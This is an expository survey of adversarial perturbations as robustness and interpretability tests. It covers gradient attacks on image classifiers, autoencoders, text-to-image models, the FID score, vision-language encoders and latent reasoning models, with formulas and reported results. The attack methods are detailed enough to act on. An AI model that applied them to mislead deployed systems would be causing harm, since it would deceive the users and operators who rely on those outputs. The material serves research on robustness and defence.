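# Adversarial perturbations as tests of robustness and transparency in generative models

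## What adversarial perturbations are and what a perturbation test measures

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to alter its output while the correct answer stays the same. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that had labelled the original correctly, labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence.

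*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces research on deliberately misleading inputs back to 2004 and gives several reasons for doing it. Someone may attack the system, for instance a spam filter. A determined search also exposes rare failures that random testing would miss, and the errors it finds measure a gap between machines and people that ordinary accuracy scores don't show. Many researchers now also use perturbations as experiments, altering part of the input, holding the rest fixed, and inferring from the output how the model works. Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred this way, partly because "small change" and "transparency" each have several meanings.

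### Classifiers and generative models

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. An image classifier passes the brightness values of the pixels through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to compute one score per label, then picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Much of the work on perturbations uses two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes).

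A generative model learns from its training data how to produce new, similar examples. A variational autoencoder does this with two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from a simple reference distribution, usually a bell curve. After training, the decoder can turn a code drawn from the reference distribution into a new image.

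A diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise added to its training images at many strengths. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until an image remains. A caption or label, supplied at every step, steers the result.

An autoregressive language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Widely used chatbots are built on these models, and many write out a chain of thought, the reasoning before the answer, in the same way.

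Generative models can also classify. For example, if a model can estimate how probable an image is as a picture of a cat and as a picture of a dog, it can adjust those estimates for how common each label is and pick the more probable label. Researchers call such a system a generative classifier.

### The definition and the first attacks

Take a model f, an input x with correct answer y, and some measure D of the distance between two inputs. An adversarial example is an input x′ that meets these conditions:

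D(x, x′) ≤ ε,  f(x′) ≠ f(x),  and the correct answer to x′ is still y.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. For images, D is most often the largest change to any single pixel, called the ℓ∞ norm, and a common budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Other tests use the overall length of the change, the ℓ2 norm. Nobody computes whether the correct answer stays the same. Carlini and colleagues describe it as an assumption that changes that are small under D do not alter the true class. This is hard to dispute for a change of eight brightness steps in a photograph, but it often fails for text.

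The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a wrong label they chose, while keeping every pixel within the valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This produced adversarial examples for every network and image they tried. In one set, AlexNet, a leading network at the time, labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich", though they showed a variety of subjects.

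The finding caused a stir because adversarial changes did far more damage than much stronger random noise. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 reduced the networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to leave the digits hardly readable, still left accuracy at 51%. The adversarial changes also carried over between models. Images built to fool one small network caused another, with differently sized layers, to misclassify 20.3% of them, while stronger random noise caused that second network no errors.

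The original search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss and θ is the model's weights. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, which shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. On MNIST, with a large ε of 0.25, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

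One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. Because the loss can have many local maxima, the attack is repeated from several random starting points within the budget, and the result with the highest loss is kept. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses fell in a narrow band. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture depends on gradients that carry usable information. Gradient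 masking blocks the gradients or makes them noisy, so a fragile model looks robust.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The mechanism is fully visible in a linear model. Suppose a classifier scores a 100 by 100 pixel image by multiplying each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight and adding the products. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the perturbation budget is 0.03, close to the usual 8/255.

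To raise the score, an attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and darkens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then adds 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to the score, so the total rises by 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the contributions are still 0.0003 in size, but they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03. The attacker's change is the same size as the random one, both per pixel and overall, but it typically has a hundred times the effect on the score. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic curve, the attacker can move the score from −1.5 to +1.5 and raise the label's probability from 18% to 82%, while the coin-flip change typically moves it by about half a percentage point.

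The shift from the chosen change grows in proportion to the number of pixels n, as ε·m·n for weights of average size m, while the shift from the random change grows only with the square root of n. With four times as many pixels, the chosen change would cause a shift of 12 and the random change a shift of 0.06. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why training on random noise protects poorly against adversarial examples. Their MNIST network, trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign examples. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, cut the error on such examples to 17.9%.

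"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also attacks a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, the error rose to 99%. The perturbation was the sign of each weight, and the paper notes that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. It looks like meaningless speckle even though every weight in the classifier can be inspected.

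Deep networks are not linear, so applying this argument to them relied on the hypothesis that they behave linearly enough. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) list rival explanations, including irregular decision boundaries and patterns in the training data that predict the label but break under small changes. They argue that the way networks pack information into their internal layers is another cause.

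### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs a model answers correctly, while robust accuracy counts an input x only if the model answers correctly on every x′ within the budget. This worst-case measure differs greatly from random testing. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

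Nobody can try every x′. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard, notes that calculating robustness exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore run attacks and publish the share of inputs that survived the strongest perturbation they tried. This share is an upper bound on the model's robustness, since a better attack can only lower it. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular model under test. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, often a very loose one.

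Mądry and colleagues turned the same worst-case idea into a training objective:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Robust accuracy has improved considerably since, but robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, so the attack causes errors on about another 18 images in every hundred. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean images.

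These percentages apply only to one budget and one kind of change. A model that resists changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture. Carlini and colleagues accept that per-pixel budgets match real threats poorly but defend them, arguing that a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones.

### Small changes to text

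Text has no equivalent of the pixel brightness scale used to measure changes to images, and counting changed characters is a poor substitute. Inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question, while a thorough rewording may leave it unchanged. Testers therefore define a "small" edit by what it preserves. For example, in the problem "Pencils come in boxes of 12. Lena buys 3 boxes. How many pencils does she have?", replacing Lena's name with another preserves the answer, 36.

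- A prefix adds something in front of the question, such as a plea that the matter is urgent or a string of characters that an automated search has found. The answer is still 36.
- A distractor is an added statement with no bearing on the answer, for instance that the shop opened five years ago.
- A paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the question.
- Altered numbers turn 3 boxes into 4. The answer is now 48, so this is not an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense. The method of solution stays the same, and testers compare accuracy on many such variants with accuracy on the original.

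Whether an edit preserves meaning can be measured. IBM's software tool *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers 68 ready-made edits in 11 families, and Tran had a separate language model judge whether each edited text still meant the same. Changes to layout and padding passed every time, and word-level noise such as typos and synonyms passed in 74% of cases. Prepended personas and emotional appeals scored poorly because the judge treated them as part of the message, so whether a prefix counts as a small change depends on who judges it. The judge found the meaning unchanged in 67% of cases for edits that the catalogue presents as natural and meaning-preserving, and in 15% for edits meant to change the content.

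*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of the text component of an image-and-text model, reports similar trouble with swapping whole tokens for near-synonyms. Its attacks change only single characters, and no edit may create a new English word, so "cat" may become "cqt" but not "car".

Edits that look harmless can change a model's answers. In Tran's examples from a multiple-choice science test, doubling a space turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Swapping easily confused words left every model's average accuracy nearly unchanged, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Comparing averages would have missed these changes. A fixed catalogue of edits is a milder test than an image attack, because nobody has searched for the worst edit to each question. A language model that withstands all 68 edits has been shown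 to be stable under typical edits, which is less than robust accuracy requires.

Open-ended requests have no single correct answer y. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined than the earlier image problems, and harder to solve and evaluate, because a general-purpose model has no single task. Perturbation tests on language models therefore tend to use mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which have known correct answers.

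### Three meanings of transparency

In policy documents, transparency mostly means access to information. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI risk framework (now under revision), defines it as how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. The document treats explaining how or why the system made a decision as a separate matter. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI developers on this kind of disclosure. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

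Researchers who study the models themselves more often use "transparency" to mean understanding of the internals. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds. A person might be able to step through the whole computation in reasonable time, be able to say what each part stands for, or know only that the training procedure reliably reaches a unique solution. A model can be transparent in one of these ways without the others. Lipton doubts that even linear models are inherently transparent once they grow large. The 10,000-weight classifier above supports this doubt, since each step is simple arithmetic but no one could hold the whole computation in mind.

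An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the process that produced the output. Lipton treats explanations given after the fact as separate from transparency, pointing out that people explain their decisions although nobody can trace the workings of their brains. Language models have made faithfulness a pressing issue because they generate reasons for their own answers, which the glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls self-explanations. A model can write out a tidy derivation that leaves out something its answer depended on.

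A developer can publish a model's weights and training data, and score well on access, while nobody knows how the model works or whether its stated reasons are the real ones. Perturbation tests bear on understanding and faithfulness. They don't measure disclosure, but they depend on it because both gradient attacks above need the model's weights. A tester without the weights must query the model many times or build the attack on a similar model and hope it works on the original.

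### Features, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers usually model a feature, a property of the input such as "is in French", as a direction in the space of those numbers. In this model, the activations are roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the property is present. Stevinson and colleagues note that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition and makes the feature directions overlap and interfere.

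Features are hard to identify when they overlap, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, an encoder maps the activations to a much longer list of entries, most of which training keeps at zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the rest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applied the method to Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, treats those entries as candidate features.

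Activation patching tests whether particular internal activations affect a model's output. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such interventions can show that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but only for the kinds of input tested.

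Whereas patching changes a model's internals, a perturbation test changes only its input. Psychologists have long worked under the same restriction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares adversarial examples with visual illusions, which have revealed a surprising amount about the brain. An experimenter induces an illusion through one eye and then tests the other. Because anatomists already knew where the signals from the two eyes merge, the experimenter can infer where the illusion arises. If it carries over, it arises in the cortex, after the signals merge, and if it does not, it arises earlier.

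Researchers have at best a partial map of how a neural network works inside. When a perturbation changes an image's label from "panda" to "gibbon", the label must depend on something in the altered pixels, but that could be a real pattern too faint for people to see, interference between overlapping features, or the combined effect of thousands of tiny weights. When the label stays the same, the model may be insensitive to the change, or the search may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. It is therefore unclear how much a changed or unchanged output reveals about a model's inner workings.

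## How perturbation tests are run on generative models

A perturbation test on a classifier ends with a comparison of two labels. A generative model returns a picture or a paragraph, and almost any change to the input alters some part of it, so testers must first decide which changes count as errors. Usually they turn the output back into something like a label. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, did this for networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They assumed that the images fall into classes a person could name, such as digits. An attack succeeded if the altered image still looked like the original but its reconstruction belonged to a class the attacker had chosen. With G for the model and yₜ for the chosen class, the attacker wants

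the x\* closest to x such that Oracle(G(x\*)) = yₜ

The oracle is an ideal judge that always recognises what an image shows. No such judge exists, so testers use a classifier, human annotators, a second language model or a question with a known answer instead. Each substitute makes mistakes, and testers spend much of their effort separating these from the model's mistakes.

### Three attacks on variational autoencoders

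Kos and colleagues imagined two people who save bandwidth by exchanging latent codes instead of images. The sender picks a photograph of a kitten from the attacker's web page and encodes it, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into some other picture, such as a request for money. To find such photographs, they minimised

λ · L(x, x\*) + ℒ(x\*)

The first term of the attack's objective is the ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images, weighted by λ. The second term, which was tested in three versions, measures how far the attack is from its goal.

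The classifier attack adds a small classifier that reads latent codes. The attacker freezes the autoencoder, trains the classifier on codes from labelled images, and then uses the ordinary classification loss for the chosen class:

ℒ = cross-entropy( f_class(f_enc(x\*)), yₜ )

This turns the problem back into an attack on a classifier, for which many methods already existed.

The reconstruction attack reuses the autoencoder's training loss, including its penalty D_KL on codes whose distribution q(z|x) strays from the reference distribution p(z). The attacker picks a target image xₜ and replaces the usual reconstruction error with the difference between two reconstructions, one of the altered image and one of the target:

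ℒ = D_KL[ q(z|x\*) ‖ p(z) ] + error( G(x\*), G(xₜ) )

The latent attack leaves out the decoder. The attacker encodes the target once, which gives a code zₜ, and pulls the altered image's code towards it:

ℒ = ‖ zₜ − f_enc(x\*) ‖₂

Kos and colleagues tested these attacks mainly on a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder that produces sharper images because its training includes a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. On MNIST, the classifier attack reduced the added classifier's accuracy to 0%, and every wrong label was the one the attacker wanted. Many of the reconstructions, however, did not show the chosen digit. Images altered to become a 4 mostly came out looking like a 5. The classifier confidently labelled codes far from anything in its training data, and the decoder could not make a plausible picture from them. Kos and colleagues therefore scored attacks by reconstructing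 the altered image, encoding the reconstruction and classifying that second code. This extra loop improved the classifier's accuracy against the attacks by 60% on average.

The latent attack did best overall and the classifier attack worst. With zero as the target on MNIST, almost every image from the latent attack reconstructed as a zero. The reconstruction attack did about as well there but took three times as long, 734 seconds per thousand images against 236, because it runs the decoder at every step. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 from the reconstruction attack, and no workable λ was found for the classifier attack. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has no natural classes, so only the latent and reconstruction attacks were compared, and the results were judged by eye.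 The reconstruction attack matched the target face better than the latent attack did, with a slightly smaller change to the input.

Random noise of the same size, added to the MNIST digits as a control, barely changed the reconstructions. The method penalises large changes but sets no fixed limit on their size. In a sample of twelve altered house numbers, two looked like zeros to a person and two more could pass for either a zero or the original digit. The correct answer may have changed in those four cases, which weakens the test. These networks are tiny by current standards, but attacks on much larger models in 2026 also used the latent attack's idea of matching an internal code instead of an output.

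### Searching for failures in text-to-image models

A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image from a prompt and random noise, which researchers also call a latent code, so there is no input photograph to stay close to. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) searched both the prompts and the noise for inputs that cause failures. Every prompt began with "A photo of a" and one of 20 common objects, and an image failed if the object was missing. This fixed opening gives the test a correct answer, which open-ended requests lack, because a photo of a cat should contain a cat whatever words come next.

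Image classifiers detected when the requested object was missing and provided the gradient for the search. The search can therefore succeed by fooling the classifiers even when the generator draws the object correctly. When Liu and colleagues used a group of standard classifiers on Stable Diffusion 2.1, human reviewers traced only 32.5% of the apparent failures to the generator. Adding a classifier trained only on outlines, which relies less on texture and style, raised the share to 77.5%.

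For the latent search, they added a perturbation d to the starting noise, with every entry between −1 and 1. The gradient has to travel back through hundreds of denoising steps and fades on the way. To get around this, they mixed a little of the perturbation directly into an intermediate step,

zₜ′ = 0.9 · zₜ + 0.1 · d

and took the gradient from there. They removed this shortcut before generating the final image. Projected gradient descent without the shortcut seemed to succeed in 64.3% of searches, but human annotators confirmed only 12.5%, and 75% of the codes it found were statistical outliers that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. With the shortcut, annotators confirmed 80.7%, and 12.7% of the codes were outliers.

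Words are harder to search because they can't be changed by small amounts. Liu and colleagues had a language model propose plausible next words, used gradients to find a damaging point near the numerical representations of those words, and appended the closest real word. They repeated this for up to ten words, which kept the prompts readable. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually gave good pictures. Replacing "and" with "fighting" left the cat out of 97% of images, and "a cat chasing a dog" had no cat in 66%. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 59.8% of prompt searches succeeded by human judgement, but success only required more than 10% of a prompt's images to fail.

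They also found a numerical token, corresponding to no real word, that made "A photo of a cat" produce images of cars every time. CLIP is a model that places images and captions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. It still placed the altered prompt closer to the cat prompt (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). A test that used CLIP to check whether a prompt had kept its meaning would therefore have accepted the altered prompt.

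These rates are for models from 2021 to 2023, which were already improving. For five object categories that the search had found brittle, ordinary random sampling produced unrelated pictures 50.5% of the time with GLIDE, 9.2% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.7% with version 2.1. DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with a larger language model, handled relations between words better, but 52.1% of prompt searches against it still succeeded.

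### Using a generator to change pose or colour

A pixel budget rules out most of the changes that a camera meets in practice, such as a new pose, a different colour or a shifted background. A generator can supply them. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. Such a network learns to turn random numbers into images while a second network learns to spot the fakes. Dunn and colleagues added a small perturbation pᵢ to the activations of each layer:

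aᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ₋₁) + σᵢ · pᵢ

Here gᵢ is the layer's normal computation, and σᵢ is how much each activation usually varies, which keeps the perturbation in proportion to that variation everywhere. The test began with a tight limit on the total perturbation, which was relaxed until the classifier gave a wrong label chosen in advance. Changes to early layers altered shapes and layout, while changes to late layers altered texture. The classifier labelled one picture of a volcano a goldfish after the sky darkened, lava appeared and the slope flattened slightly.

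This procedure does not guarantee that the altered image still shows a volcano, so a labeller who did not know the purpose of the study checked the images. Dunn and colleagues discarded those whose true label had changed. Their method fooled all four classifiers on more than 80% of the starting images.

| Classifier | Mean change needed, first six layers | Mean change needed, last six layers |
|---|---|---|
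| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (Engstrom) | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training ("Fast") | 29 | 102 |

A larger number means a more robust classifier, but numbers are comparable only within a column. Adversarial training on pixels made ResNet-50 much harder to fool with fine texture and much easier to fool with changes of shape and layout. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training makes a classifier rely less on texture and more on large-scale properties, where it can still pick up fragile patterns. On MNIST they found neither the gain nor the loss for coarse changes.

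Carlini and colleagues' argument for per-pixel budgets concerns models that fail this narrow test. Dunn and colleagues' results are mixed for models trained to do well on it. When they allowed changes to all layers of the BigGAN generator, the two adversarially trained networks withstood mean changes of 36 and 35, compared with 4.2 and 36 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and EfficientNet. The adversarially trained networks did worse than both ordinary ones only when changes were confined to the early layers. The classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, and the test covers only changes that BigGAN can generate.

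### Moving the image-quality score

Some tests judge a generator's pictures as a set instead of one at a time. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Inception, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, turns every image into a list of features. The tester summarises the real images' features by their mean μ_R and covariance Σ_R, does the same for the generated images, and computes

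FID = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + Tr( Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical sets score 0, and lower is better. Since Inception is an ordinary network, the score inherits its weaknesses. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, pushed each ImageNet photograph's features away from their original position while changing no pixel by more than 0.01, between two and three of the 255 brightness steps. The altered set looked the same as the original but scored about 7,900.

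They then did the reverse, starting from random noise and adjusting each image until its features matched those of a real photograph. The images still looked like noise but scored 1.05, better than the 2.65 that StyleGANv2, then a leading generator, scored on the face photographs it had learned from. The score was also misleading without any attack. A setting that gave StyleGANv2 cleaner faces scored 21.81, far worse than the 2.65 for a setting with more visible defects. Some of that penalty may be fair, since the cleaner setting also changes how varied the faces are.

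Alfarra and colleagues replaced Inception with adversarially trained versions. The same 0.01 change then moved the score to at most 21 on ImageNet, and to 4.5 with the most robust version. A change of 0.03 still moved the most robust version's score to 264.6, so adversarial training protects the score only against small changes. If a perturbed generator's FID jumps, a tester can't tell from the number alone whether the images got worse or Inception's features misrepresent them. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with their classifiers and resolved it by asking people.

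### Attacks on the image encoder of a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words. Its image encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each one, a small connecting network translates these vectors, and a language model reads them together with the question. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients through the whole model towards a particular answer, but attacking only the encoder takes less computation. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested four open models whose encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of all the weights. An encoder attack also needs no question, so one altered image can disrupt many tasks.

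In the attack of Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, the perturbation δ simply makes the patch vectors as unlike the originals as the budget allows:

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the encoder, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At 4/255, the average score for agreement with human captions across three models fell from 104.8 to 5.8. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 33.3% to 8.1%. Accuracy on general questions about pictures fell proportionally less, from 66.2% to 36.3%. Mei and colleagues found that the models attended less to the image and more to the question when answering general questions than when captioning, which may explain the difference.

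The attack's effect depended heavily on which part of the encoder's output it targeted. Encoders of this type also produce one summary vector for the whole picture, which earlier attacks targeted. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the caption score was 25.5 after attacks on the summary vector and 7.1 after attacks on the patches. The language model reads the patches, so damage to the summary vector affects it only indirectly.

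Mei and colleagues also tested perturbations on encoders other than the one they were crafted against, using a larger budget of 8/255. Images crafted against TeCoA, an adversarially trained encoder, lowered the caption score of LLaVA with its ordinary encoder from 115.5 to 22.1. Images crafted against the ordinary encoder did not harm LLaVA with TeCoA. Robust encoders protected the models that used them, but attackers could also use them to craft more effective perturbations against models with other encoders.

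The models in those tests date from 2023, and the attacks only had to make the answers wrong. Making a model describe a particular different picture is harder. Zini and colleagues used encoder-only attacks with budgets of 0.05 to 0.20 of the brightness range, well above 4/255. They disrupted the description in at least 93% of cases on every model but obtained the chosen description in only 2% to 47%. At the smallest budget, the attacks disrupted Phi-3.5-Vision's description 93% of the time and produced the chosen one 2% of the time, so a tester could call the model fragile or robust depending on which result they counted. A second language model judged both outcomes by comparing one-sentence descriptions.

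Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, used a stricter standard and smaller budgets. They tested Qwen3-VL, a model from 2025 that passes each picture to its language model as four sets of vectors. Their loss pulls every vector towards the one at the same position in a target picture:

ℒ = − average over all sets s and positions i of cos( f_s,i(x + δ), f_s,i(x_target) )

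This attack resembles the latent attack of 2017 but uses thousands of small codes instead of one. An attack succeeded completely only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present and denied that the original object was there, each in a separate conversation. At 2/255, the model confirmed the target in 35.0% of 469 image pairs, but the attack succeeded completely in 8.7%. At 4/255, the figures were 80.6% and 38.2%. Results on the older Qwen2.5-VL were similar, with 33.0% complete success at 4/255.

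One comparison attack optimised the image towards the output text, the target's name, and its complete success rate stayed at about 24% from 4/255 up to 16/255. It could make the model name the target but rarely made it deny the original. Another, adapted from an attack that compares whole pictures, never succeeded completely. At 16/255 it made the model deny the original object in 31% of images but name the target in only about 0.5%. Removing an object from a model's description and inserting another are therefore separate effects, and a test that only searches the answer for the target's name would miss the removal.

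Many attacks that failed the strict standard partly succeeded, and at 4/255, 42.4% of the images made the model confirm the target without fully replacing the original. Even complete successes could blend the two pictures, as when the model described the target's tabby cat lying on the original's sunlit stone steps. On video, a budget of 1/255, a single brightness step per pixel, gave complete success in 35.9% of 128 pairs. The videos came from a different dataset, so the difference from the image results has more than one possible cause.

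Zhang and colleagues computed each perturbation with full access to the model and gave it the altered file directly, without compression or resizing. The results therefore show how the model responds to such an input, but not how easily someone could deliver one. Zhang and colleagues used one language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score every response and did not check its scores against human judgement. On the older LLaVA-1.5, their method did not converge within the 500 steps they allowed, which provides little evidence about whether that model is robust.

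### Models that reason in vectors

Most reasoning models write out a chain of thought. A latent reasoning model instead computes a short series of vectors, typically around ten, and then answers. This saves a lot of computation, but people can't read the intermediate steps, and continuous vectors might also be easier to disrupt. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues tested whether they are, mainly on mathematics problems with known answers, so they needed no judge to score the answers.

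They put a few tokens in front of each problem and left the problem itself unchanged. A gradient-guided search chose the tokens to maximise

p(chosen wrong answer) − p(correct answer)

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, five tokens had these effects on accuracy:

| Model | Reasons in | Unaltered | With five-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | words | 40.67% | 25.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | words | 77.33% | 61.44% |
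| CODI | vectors | 56.00% | 3.89% |
| CoLaR | vectors | 27.33% | 0.22% |
| SIM-CoT | vectors | 42.67% | 0.89% |
| PCCoT | vectors | 48.33% | 1.11% |
| RoT | vectors | 24.33% | 4.22% |

CODI's accuracy fell 52 points, from 56% to 4%, while Llama-3.2-1B, the model its developers built it on, lost 15 points. The DeepSeek model fell from 77% to 61%, while CoLaR, which is built on it, lost nearly all its accuracy. CODI also lost more than the DeepSeek model, but those two are not a matched pair. All seven models are small, and Chen and colleagues used samples of 100 to 300 problems per dataset, so the results may not hold for larger systems.

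Models that reason in words may look more robust than latent reasoning models partly because the attack works less well on them. Gradients can pass through every step of a latent reasoning model, but a model that reasons in words picks a discrete token at each step, which blocks the gradient and probably makes the search weaker. A second test, by Chen and colleagues, needs no gradients. They put irrelevant sentences containing numbers in front of the problems and counted a problem as solved only if the model answered it correctly with every sentence in a fixed pool. The models that reason in words still kept clearly more of their accuracy.

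Numbers were especially harmful to CODI. On GSM8K, number tokens appeared in 70.06% of the prefixes the search found for CODI, but in 0.93% of those for Llama. When Chen and colleagues barred number tokens from the search, CODI's accuracy fell only to 26%, compared with 7.78% when the search could use them.

They then tested whether the damage passed through the vectors. They ran each problem with and without its prefix and swapped the reasoning between the two runs, a form of activation patching. With the problem unaltered but the vectors taken from the attacked run, CoLaR dropped from 27.33% to 1.00%, while RoT dropped only from 24.33% to 23.67%. CODI fell from 56% to 33%, and giving it clean vectors with the attacked problem brought it back only to 25.67%, so the prefix seems to have harmed it both through the vectors and directly. Qwen3-0.6B, which reasons in words, recovered almost fully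 when given its own clean reasoning, reaching 70.33% on attacked problems compared with 70.67% on unaltered ones.

Chen and colleagues attacked latent reasoning models for images. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 to push the models toward a chosen wrong answer. On V\*, a benchmark of questions about details in large pictures, the accuracy of a model called LVR fell from 72.00% to 0.33%. Qwen2.5-VL, on which LVR is built, fell from 42.00% to 8.67%, so the weakness is not limited to latent reasoning. When Chen and colleagues replaced LVR's reasoning vectors with zeros on unaltered pictures, its accuracy stayed at 72.00%. The vectors of SkiLa, another of these models, hardly varied, so on one benchmark the vectors for a clean picture and its attacked copy were about as similar as those for two unrelated questions. The researchers suspect that these models settle on an answer before the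 latent steps begin, and the attack targets that point.

Comparing and swapping vectors can show whether they change and whether the answer depends on them, but according to the paper, these methods "cannot fully explain how latent reasoning contributes to final answers". The paper calls for finer interventions to establish when a model actually uses its latent steps.

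## The view that robust models have features people can understand

Some researchers expect models that withstand small perturbations to be easier to understand. They think a fragile model reacts to patterns that people can't see, and that making it robust pushes it towards visible ones. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) write that interpretability and adversarial robustness "could be two sides of the same coin" and list evidence that each can improve the other. Adversarial training gives models features that people find easier to interpret, and several techniques meant to make models easier to interpret, such as penalising large input gradients, also make them harder to attack. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers.

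### Gradients and inverted images

The gradient used in an attack has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, did this for ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, with no processing except clipping extreme values and rescaling. The pictures from ordinary networks looked like noise, while those from adversarially trained networks traced edges and other features that matter to people.

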